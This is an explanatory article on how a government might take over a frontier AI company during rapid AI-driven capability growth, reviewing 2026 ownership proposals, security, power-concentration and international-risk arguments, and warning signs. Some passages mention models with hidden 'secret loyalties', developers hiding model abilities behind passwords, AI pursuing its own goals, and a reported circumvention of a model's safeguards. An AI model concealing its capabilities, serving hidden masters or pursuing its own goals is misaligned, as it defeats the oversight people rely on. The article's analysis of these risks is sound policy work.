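# Emergency nationalization of a frontier AI company during rapid capability growth

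## What emergency nationalization of an AI company would mean

In an emergency nationalization, the state takes control of a frontier AI company within days or weeks. It may become the owner, or it may only take possession of the company and direct its operations. Frontier AI companies are the few firms able to train the most capable models; American discussions usually name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. No government has yet taken one over. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, nationalization was discussed mostly by safety researchers and scenario writers and in classified settings until early that year, when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models.

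In a hypothetical case, a company's researchers use its best model in January much as programmers elsewhere do. By June, an unreleased successor writes nearly all the code, proposes experiments, runs them overnight and reads the results. The company estimates its speed multiplier, or how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without, at 3. In September the estimate reaches 6, and the chief executive tells officials in Washington. At that multiplier, in the two months a government can easily spend on meetings and legal drafts, the company would do research that would take a year without AI help, and more if the multiplier keeps rising. The public doesn't know about the new model because the company hasn't released it, and the officials have only the company's word for the multiplier.

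This would be the beginning of what researchers call an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each model would speed up work on the next by more than the last one did, so each generation would arrive sooner than the one before. Whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off depends on what else the research needs. Experiments consume computing power, and a company whose model writes code a hundred times faster still has to wait for chips to test it. Officials are unlikely to get a clear signal that the process has started. The Cairo Review says self-improving AI may be less than a year away, but it expects no single event comparable to the first atomic test and notes that nobody has a clear definition of the takeoff.

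Some parts of the case resemble events already reported. Axios reported in November 2026 (reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, confirmed part of this and said that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. The report suggests that the most capable systems now stay inside the companies for some time before outsiders see them. However, it is a journalist's account of what staff believe rather than a measurement, and it concerns the safety of releasing models more than the speed of research.

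### What the state would be taking over

Much of the value of such a company lies outside the buildings that a government could seize. Its central asset is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These are stored in files that an intruder or a departing employee can copy, and anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model. To run it at scale or train a successor, the company needs compute (chips, data centres and power), much of which it may rent from a cloud provider with other customers.

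The government would also need the code that trains and tests the models, and the data, including records of earlier experiments. With only the weights, it could run the current model but would struggle to build the next one. It would need the staff too, because a fairly small number of them know from experience how to keep a large training run going and what to do when it fails.

All this depends on contracts. The Cairo Review lists cloud agreements, chip purchases, energy deals, sales to other businesses, consumer products and a labour market in which rivals compete for the same researchers. A takeover that broke an essential contract could stop the work the state meant to control. If the AI laboratory is one division of a larger group, as Google DeepMind is within Alphabet, the state would also have to decide which parts of the group belong to the laboratory.

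### Owning, directing, and deciding on release

Nationalization ordinarily means that the state takes ownership of a private firm. Ownership gives only indirect control of a laboratory, because shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the executives, who decide which training runs go ahead. Some shares carry no vote. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that any public stake should sit in a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights, because a state that owns part of a company may become reluctant to investigate it. Kim's newspaper column of November 2026, *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals for non-voting public shares, which would pass profits on to citizens, and for golden shares, which would give the government a veto when public safety is under threat. The size of a holding is therefore a poor guide to the power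 it carries, since a single golden share can block a decision that a large non-voting stake cannot.

The state can direct a company's operations without owning it. A state appointee then decides how to allocate computing power, which experiments to run, who may log in and who works on what. In a seizure, the state takes possession of the operations and directs them, though legal ownership may not change. In a conservatorship, a state-appointed manager temporarily takes over the powers of the board and the shareholders, and the shareholders keep their shares.

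The narrowest power is deciding whether, and on what terms, a model may leave the company. The Cairo Review treats the dispute as mainly about this power, custody of the models and control over access, and regards formal seizure as only the most extreme form of control. Its main evidence comes from mid-2026, when the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Many details remain classified or in dispute, so the episode is poor evidence on whether the restriction was right. It is better evidence on procedure, because the agencies, the White House and the cloud provider appear to have worked out as they went along who would decide.

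A bill now in committee in Congress would make this kind of power standing law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and the department could order them to disconnect or disable a dangerous system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The companies would stay private, though they could forfeit assets for violations.

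In the Monday case, authority only over release would achieve almost nothing, because the company has not asked to release its model. It is using the model internally for research, which would continue even if the government refused permission to publish. Amodei came closer to addressing this problem on 30 November 2026, when he suggested, among other measures, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan. Such a rule would cover internal use, but someone inside the company would need to check that people follow it.

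### The gradual path to state control

Most writers on the subject expect the state to move gradually. The Cairo Review describes a path that begins with companies reporting their large training runs, computing clusters and security incidents, and officials testing models. The United States took a first step in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to share safety-test results. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Trump's June 2026 order rejected licensing but set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Several AI executives reportedly now think the government expects that access.

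The next stage is conditional permission, in which officials gain access to training runs, some deployments need approval, only vetted users may reach certain capabilities, and the government has a say over releasing weights. Operational integration comes after that. Companies run classified development alongside commercial work, depend on defence customers, get priority for chips and power, and let the government direct part of their capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint the government or a crisis breaks out. The essay's reasons for this order are practical, because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

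Before seizing a company, a government can increase its control while leaving the company privately owned, which is commonly called soft nationalization. The tools for this already exist in other industries. The US nuclear regulator posts resident inspectors at power plants, and a similar official could work permanently inside an AI company. In 2008 the government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship and replaced their chief executives, which shows how far intervention can go without a full purchase. Measures between these two include government seats on the board, a joint committee of officials and managers, prior approval for large training runs, checks on customers and limits on the use of computing power. A government can combine these measures as its worries grow, and stop when it has enough control.

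Those who expect this outcome argue mainly that a security agency wants protected weights, early warning and assured access to the best models, and can get much of that through contracts and regulation without paying for a whole company, running a consumer business or driving away the competition that produced the models. This argument is strong for ordinary years, but it depends on each measure having time to work before the next becomes necessary, and on the company's managers being willing and able to do what the state asks.

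Neither holds in the Monday case. The Cairo Review predicts private ownership under heavy state supervision unless a sudden jump in capability changes the political calculation. It says the developments that could push Washington further include a model that can do research on its own and a leap in capability that officials learn of too late. At the invented company, both happen on the same day. The government's options then depend a good deal on how far it has already moved along the gradual path. If it already has inspectors at the company and an agreed right to halt a training run, it may not need a seizure at all. Otherwise, it has to acquire the knowledge and authority it needs during the crisis.

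A state with stronger tools for controlling AI companies has less reason to seize them, as China illustrates. Beijing can already steer its AI companies through model registration, data rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would tighten these controls first, even in a crisis, partly because an outright takeover could drive away researchers and sap the commercial energy the laboratories depend on.

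Some writers define nationalization more broadly. Kalash includes equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls, and concludes that nationalization has already begun, whether or not the outright seizure that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast ever happens. This definition is fair for describing a trend but too loose for an emergency, because most of these measures would not let an official quickly order a halt to a training run.

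### The ownership proposals of 2026

Several prominent Americans called for public ownership of AI companies in 2026. Most had goals other than control in an emergency, and they proposed mechanisms suited to those goals.

The most detailed plan is Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in their own shares. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders's staff estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies payouts of $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. Companies that combine AI with other business would have to split the two.

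Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. Sen. Bernie Sanders says in his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the public must be able to slow AI down. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a resolution that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. The bill would also bar it from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, though American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* doubts anyone could enforce this. The ban could hinder an attempt to slow all the companies at once.

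The bill would work too slowly to serve as an emergency measure. The tax would fall due 90 days after enactment, and the president would have to nominate commissioners from a list supplied by Congress and have the Senate confirm them. The bill is also unlikely to pass. On 14 August 2026, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the day of introduction, when the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it virtually no chance of passing. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, but he was asking Congress to legislate,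 and the speech gave the government no emergency powers.

In June, President Trump considered having the government buy shares in AI firms as a "partnership with the American public". His advisers disagreed over where to put the shares. TAG24 relays a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to seed investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, and an analyst there who notes that Congress approved none of the stakes. They include 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel,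 which Trump obtained by asking its chief executive. These stakes show that the White House can acquire shares quickly when a company agrees, but they are much weaker evidence of what it could do if a company refused.

In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose turning the two firms into public agencies if they fail. Congress would oversee research as it does in the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the computing as a utility. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI, an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, as fanciful. They would cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. A failing company is cheap, and its staff have fewer places to go. In the Monday case, however, the company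 is worth more each week, and a government that let its researchers leave could lose the ability to control what it had just taken over.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman gives the reasons closest to those in the emergency. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 30 October 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would step in only when a model threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because he distrusts the companies, he wonders whether such forecasts are partly sales talk. An official on that Monday would have the same doubt about the multiplier of 6.

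## The case for and against taking the company over

The best-known argument for putting advanced AI under government command comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable models under control, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts that officials will step in once they understand that companies are about to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. He thinks no government would leave that to a start-up. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that the forecast involves a good deal of speculation. But Aschenbrenner also gives reasons for preferring government control, and most of them do not depend on his timeline.

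### Theft, command and safety

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft alone would justify a government project. A thief who copied the weights of a superintelligent model could ignore every precaution its developers took. He doubts that a private company could protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. That level of protection would require vetting and monitoring researchers, moving them into sealed government facilities, limiting their freedom to leave, and guarding the data centres against physical attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national programme, makes the stronger claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly already penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since a company that discovers a theft has little reason to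 publicize it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses five levels of protection for model weights defined by RAND, a research organization. When he wrote, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Only the top two would stop a determined state. He expects companies to avoid those two levels unless the government makes every company comply, because the restrictions slow research and deter recruits. Some restrictions would also be illegal for a company to adopt on its own, since an American company may not turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it. This is good evidence that the state has to help with security, but weaker evidence for a takeover, because the state could impose the same protection on a company that stays private.

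Aschenbrenner also objects to letting one executive control what he regards as the most powerful of weapons. He considers it plausible that the head of a private laboratory could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government without the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. He doesn't trust company boards to prevent this. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The US government already has the means to kill or subdue most of its citizens, but it is restrained by courts, laws and habits that have lasted for centuries, such as officers' refusal to follow illegal orders.

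Ajeya Cotra has a similar worry about private power. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Cotra observes that the leading companies are within a few months of one another, but thinks an intelligence explosion could give the leader unprecedented power. At the hypothetical company's multiplier of 6, a three-month lead would equal a year and a half of ordinary research. Cotra also expects people to depend increasingly on AI for protection against other AI, so everyone outside the leading company could be left defenceless.

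On safety, Aschenbrenner imagines that tests of whether the current model shares its developers' goals have come back ambiguous, and that the next model may be worse. A three-month delay would allow more checking, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks rules that take years of careful evaluation to write would be useless here, and that someone with the authority of a wartime commander has to decide whether to delay. He admits he isn't confident a government would choose well, but he thinks start-ups with commercial rivals are in a worse position to do it.

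Aschenbrenner has in mind something looser than a seizure. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. They would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily". The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* overstates this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. He wants the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to give it time to improve security, prepare officials and build a working merged laboratory. If it steps in only at the very end, he expects chaos, with the weights already stolen. An emergency takeover is therefore close to the outcome he wants to avoid, and his reasoning supports it only if the alternative is leaving the company alone.

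### What has become of the forecast

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027 and a government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He also expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. None of this had happened by early December 2026, though the period he gave for the project had only just begun.

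Opinion has shifted in parts of Congress. In November, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown in September, citing competition with China, and the companies signed only a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. When TIME asked him whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's stake in Intel, which came without a board seat. So far, Washington has moved towards the informal arrangements Aschenbrenner predicted but has gained little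 of the control he thought essential.

He would not treat the delay as evidence against his forecast. He compares it to early 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country and spending trillions within a few weeks. The atomic bomb project also began slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his early research, and for months an American committee ignored a British report from March 1941 that a bomb was coming. A full-scale effort started only that December. These precedents show that a government can change course abruptly after long neglect. They also make the forecast hard to test before the end of 2028, because both inaction and sudden action fit it.

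### Whether a company can slow down alone

A company that promises to pause when its models become dangerous has to be able to afford the pause. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. Common Dreams' October 2026 opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that these commitments, together with quarterly guidance to shareholders once the company goes public, would discourage a pause even if its own safety researchers recommended one. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company cannot let its rivals gain on it at present and that he knew of hardly any workable proposals for limiting the speed of AI development, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed a report in The Information. He had said a few weeks earlier, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI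 amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety rather than business pressure must set the company's pace.

He may have been sincere both times. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and wants four months to check a model before using it to build the next one. By the end it will be a month behind, unless its rival stops too. Its managers may also believe the rival is more careless, which gives even a safety-minded company a reason to keep going. Companies can manage short delays, as Anthropic showed when it put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but in an intelligence explosion they might need much longer ones.

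Taking over one company would not remove this competitive pressure, because its competitors would still be operating. The government would have to stop them too, and if it has the power to do that, it could have ordered the first company to stop without taking it over. Competition is therefore at least as good a reason for a common rule for all the leading companies as it is for seizing one. Advocates of a takeover can reply that a rule works only if someone can see what happens inside the company and enforce the rule, which a takeover makes easier unless inspectors are already in place.

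### What industry leaders have said

Altman said while answering questions on X around the start of March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". SoylentNews quotes him as adding that a government takeover did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important.

The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sparks debate*. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman was defending that deal and had reasons to sound deferential. He wrote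 that he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as though they had more power than the government, but he also called the government's treatment of Anthropic an "extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

OpenAI has not behaved as if it wanted the government to take it over. In the same session, a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, answered that they would not, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was proposing a 5 percent government stake in each leading company, which would give the government money but very little control.

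The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that by October Altman was describing three possible endgames to his staff. As Inc. Russia summarizes them, none is a takeover by one government. The first is an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second would merge the large laboratories into a body like CERN, the European physics centre, or place them under one, and that body would supply models to member countries. In the third, a single developer's self-improving AI would gain so much economic power that other companies could no longer get computing power.

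Other executives have spoken of nationalization mostly as a threat. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned colleagues that the state will take the industry's technology if the industry eliminates office jobs and refuses to help the military. According to Futurism, Elon Musk replied that this was a good point. Neither argued that a government would run a laboratory better.

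### Political control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both outright government ownership and partial control through stakes and profit-sharing. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralized experiments, which he sees as the way a society discovers which ideas work. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and their choices would be political. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech, and he would rather address AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

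This is a strong objection to permanent public ownership. It applies less directly to the hypothetical company, because its best model isn't on the market and customers and competitors can't learn anything about it. General rules might also come too late, which is Aschenbrenner's complaint about regulation. But Thierer's worry about politics becomes more serious in an emergency, because officials would take control before anyone had agreed on limits.

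The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how the government might use an AI company it had taken over. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the department's terms, lose the business and say it would go to court. A government-appointed manager could not easily have done the same. There is also some evidence on the other side. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement included safeguards on surveillance and on human oversight of force, so the department was apparently willing to accept limits from a supplier it wanted to work with.

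### One Western project or several

A government that takes over one company may soon want to merge the others into it, to end the race among them or to pool their chips. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organization that researches the transition to advanced AI, compare a single Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They consider the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power, and their conclusions are tentative.

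Nationalization would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps by less than expected, because teams inside a single project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies even without a takeover. Competition also does some good, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. But each additional project is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control.

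The effect on the race with China is harder to work out because it depends on the size of the American lead. A country that is a year ahead, but not one that is three months ahead, can stop for six months to solve a safety problem and still be first. Combining all Western computing power might lengthen the lead and so make a later pause easier. But Hadshar and Davidson list several things that could cancel the gain. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might centralize too, possibly faster, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A project that politicians had justified as a race against China would also be hard to stop at the crucial moment.

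Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would want them more. The project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. Its greater appeal as a target could bring heavier and earlier attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Terrorists and weaker states would probably fail to steal the weights more often, but China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive, might not. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies to a high standard.

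The clearest difference they find between having one project and having several concerns power. With one project, no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would be under no pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI with which to defend its interests. It would also become closely entangled with the government, partly because it would not have to share the president's attention with other companies.

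These conditions make a coup easier. A small group could keep the best systems for itself, or could train a model with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve particular people while appearing to serve everyone. Fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. This risk challenges Aschenbrenner's confidence in American institutions. Officers who refuse illegal orders protect a country because a coup needs many people to carry it out. If AI can do the work of those people, a president or an agency head may no longer need their consent. Aschenbrenner makes this point about company employees and chief executives, and it applies equally to the officials who would replace those executives.

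Defenders of a takeover can rightly reply that a chief executive has the same opportunity and faces no election. But a company doesn't command an army, and combining superintelligence with the state's existing powers removes one of the few independent bodies able to resist either. A central project could have legal checks, such as outside scrutiny of its capabilities, a ban on lobbying, or a duty to let other companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these checks would last, because a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, doesn't have to behave well to survive and can abandon a policy once it is strong enough.

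Their best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because of this danger, but they stress that they could easily be wrong. The guess depends partly on how they rate other risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might accept a lot of political danger for a better chance of stopping in time.

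They also dispute that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but the market can support two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments can pursue security through contracts. They suggest keeping a leading company under control through outside oversight of its training and a duty to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computation. An official worried about the hypothetical company's lead could impose such duties without seizing it, but only if there were time to write and enforce them.

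### Alarm abroad

Most of these arguments compare a government project with private development. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, prefer neither. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. In one, called a US National Project, the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic development, by nationalizing companies or by other means, and races for a decisive military advantage.

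Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail. The United States may not have a large enough lead. Dangerous capabilities may spread to terrorists. War may break out. Progress may stall for lack of chips or ideas. The AI may pursue its own goals, or it may not deliver a decisive advantage because, for example, rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Finally, someone may use it to seize power at home. To succeed, the project must avoid all seven. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each one, it would avoid them all slightly less than half the time. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, since Barnett and Scher give no probabilities, but it shows how a plan can be likely to fail even when each individual risk is small.

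They think a national project would cut the risk of misuse from high to low, compared with leaving companies lightly regulated, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models. They also think it would raise the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high, while the risk of losing control of the AI would stay high. These ratings are their own judgements, but cast doubt on the assumption that state control makes the technology itself safer.

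The risk of war would increase because of how other governments would interpret the takeover. China could interpret a national project as a weapons programme, and might respond by joining the race or threatening to sabotage the project. Russia might threaten nuclear war if the United States attempted an intelligence explosion. An emergency seizure would be an especially strong signal, because governments rarely take over trillion-dollar companies for minor reasons. Belfield reasons that a state that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or use coercion, from cyberattacks to military strikes.

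Supporters of a takeover can reply that rivals would be alarmed anyway if they learned that a private American company was running an intelligence explosion, and that the US government could then promise them nothing about it. A government that controlled the company could halt the research and offer to prove that it had. Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt, accept part of this argument. They note that centralizing development would leave fewer developers to stop, and that a national project could turn into an effort to build the technology for verifying a halt. But the project's leaders would have to recognize the danger and then give up the power the project had brought them. Much therefore depends on the purpose the government announces on the first day, because a takeover meant to beat rivals would invite the response that Barnett and Scher fear, whereas rivals could at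 least try to verify a halt.

### An allied partnership

Belfield's alternative is a US-led partnership of allied governments and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies contribute money and parts in return for access. He ranks the options on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | US with allies | US government alone | Private companies |
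|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Security against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Avoiding harmful races | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding conflict between states | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Resistance to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasibility | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the ranks gives private companies and a purely national project 16 each, and the allied project 10. The sum is crude, since the qualities differ in importance and the ranks are one researcher's opinion. Still, the pattern matches the other analyses. Moving from private to national control improves legitimacy, security and safety, but makes races, conflict and misuse more likely.

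Including allies would give rivals less reason to fear a surprise attack, because a president would find it difficult to persuade several governments and companies in secret to join one. The members would have to share risk assessments before each large training run, and could pass edited versions to an adversary to reassure it. Allies also control things the project needs, including Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and could withhold them from a project that shut them out.

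The obvious objection to Belfield's plan is espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, passed the secrets of the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Belfield would keep the computers on American soil under American guard, and he points out that Washington already shares its most sensitive intelligence with a few close allies. In an emergency, the more serious problem is that his plan is slow. The members first agree on a pilot and then order the next generation of chips, because other customers have already bought the current one. Every year or two after that, they decide whether to expand. Governments could not set up such a project in the weeks they would have in the hypothetical case, though a president could invite allies into a company that the United States had already taken over. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the best form an international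 project could take, but Forethought describes most of it as work in progress on a line of research that it doesn't plan to continue.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Whether the state would be a safer owner than the firm can partly be tested. Expert teams could try to steal model weights from a company under government protection and from a government facility, to see whether government possession adds any security. Tests could also show whether inspectors can find a secret loyalty deliberately planted in a model. If they can't, putting a single group in charge of the best model is much more dangerous, whether the group consists of officials or executives. The best evidence of officials' political restraint would be how they use the smaller powers they already have, and whether they accept court rulings against them. Critics say governments lack the competence to run a laboratory.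 Advocates can answer that the existing managers could keep running it under orders, but officials would still need to understand enough to give sensible orders.

No one can yet measure the United States' lead over China as well as this question requires. Barnett and Scher explain that testing a rival's public models may mislead, because developers can hide abilities behind a password and no known test can establish the upper limit of what a model can do. They suggest tracking chips and data centres, watching electricity grids for signs of training runs, and noting when experts stop publishing. If such evidence showed China only a few months behind, the United States could lose its lead through a disorderly takeover. If the gap were two years, the government would have time for a slow one. Evidence that China had already copied the weights would weaken both the fear of losing the lead and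 the claim that a seizure could protect it. China's response to milder steps, such as inspectors or a stop order, would also suggest how it might react to a seizure.

The disagreement about speed is the most confusing, because some people want AI research to go faster and others want it to slow down. Belfield thinks full nationalization is unlikely and expects the government to prefer willing partners. Executives and staff hold much of their wealth in company shares, and technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, so a government that cut investors out of AI's profits could damage the whole stock market. If researchers also left, a seizure could destroy much of what the state hoped to gain. That is close to a decisive objection for someone who wants America to win a race. But slower research is the point of a takeover for someone who wants to stop an intelligence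 explosion, and they would worry more about losing the people who know how to check the models.

The hypothetical company complicates both positions because its model already does much of the research. If research is still limited mainly by people, a walkout would slow it down, but if it is limited mainly by chips, merging several companies' computers might speed it up even with fewer staff. The company's records could help distinguish these cases before anyone acts, by showing how much progress continued when senior researchers were away or when the company moved chips to other work. If progress depends mostly on chips, the state could lose half the staff while research continues at nearly full speed, with far fewer people able to understand the results.

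## When to act: warning signs, what officials can see, and how much time there is

In the hypothetical case, the chief executive's multiplier of 6 is only a claim, and officials need a way to decide whether it justifies a takeover. An essay in the Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington towards directing part of a laboratory's work or even seizing the laboratory. The essay does not quantify them, but officials could check each one.

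One warning sign is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyberattacks, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if the company says a general release would be unsafe. Testers can measure hacking ability by asking the model to break into systems built for the purpose. To measure autonomous research ability, they could give it a problem that the company has solved but not published, and record how far it gets without help. The companies also watch for their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities.

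Another trigger is a loss of visibility, when officials learn too late about a large training run or a jump in capability, or can't evaluate it independently. They can check for delays by comparing when a company finished training a model with when they heard about it. The essay also lists military dependence, which the government can measure by using its own records to identify which operations would stop if the company withdrew its model. The last trigger is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole in controls on offshore computing, or evidence that a rival has built frontier models into its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American lead. Intelligence agencies would have to confirm most of this.

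Military dependence and a foreign breakthrough would give a government reasons to want control of a company, but neither would show that an intelligence explosion had begun inside it. To tell whether one has begun, officials need to know how much of the company's research AI does and how much that speeds up the research.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses the research organization Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude had reached AL4 on 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but had not reached AL5 on any of it.

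A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relied on its own models to assess how much of the work its models were doing. If a high score brought a risk of government takeover, Anthropic would also have a reason to define the levels more strictly.

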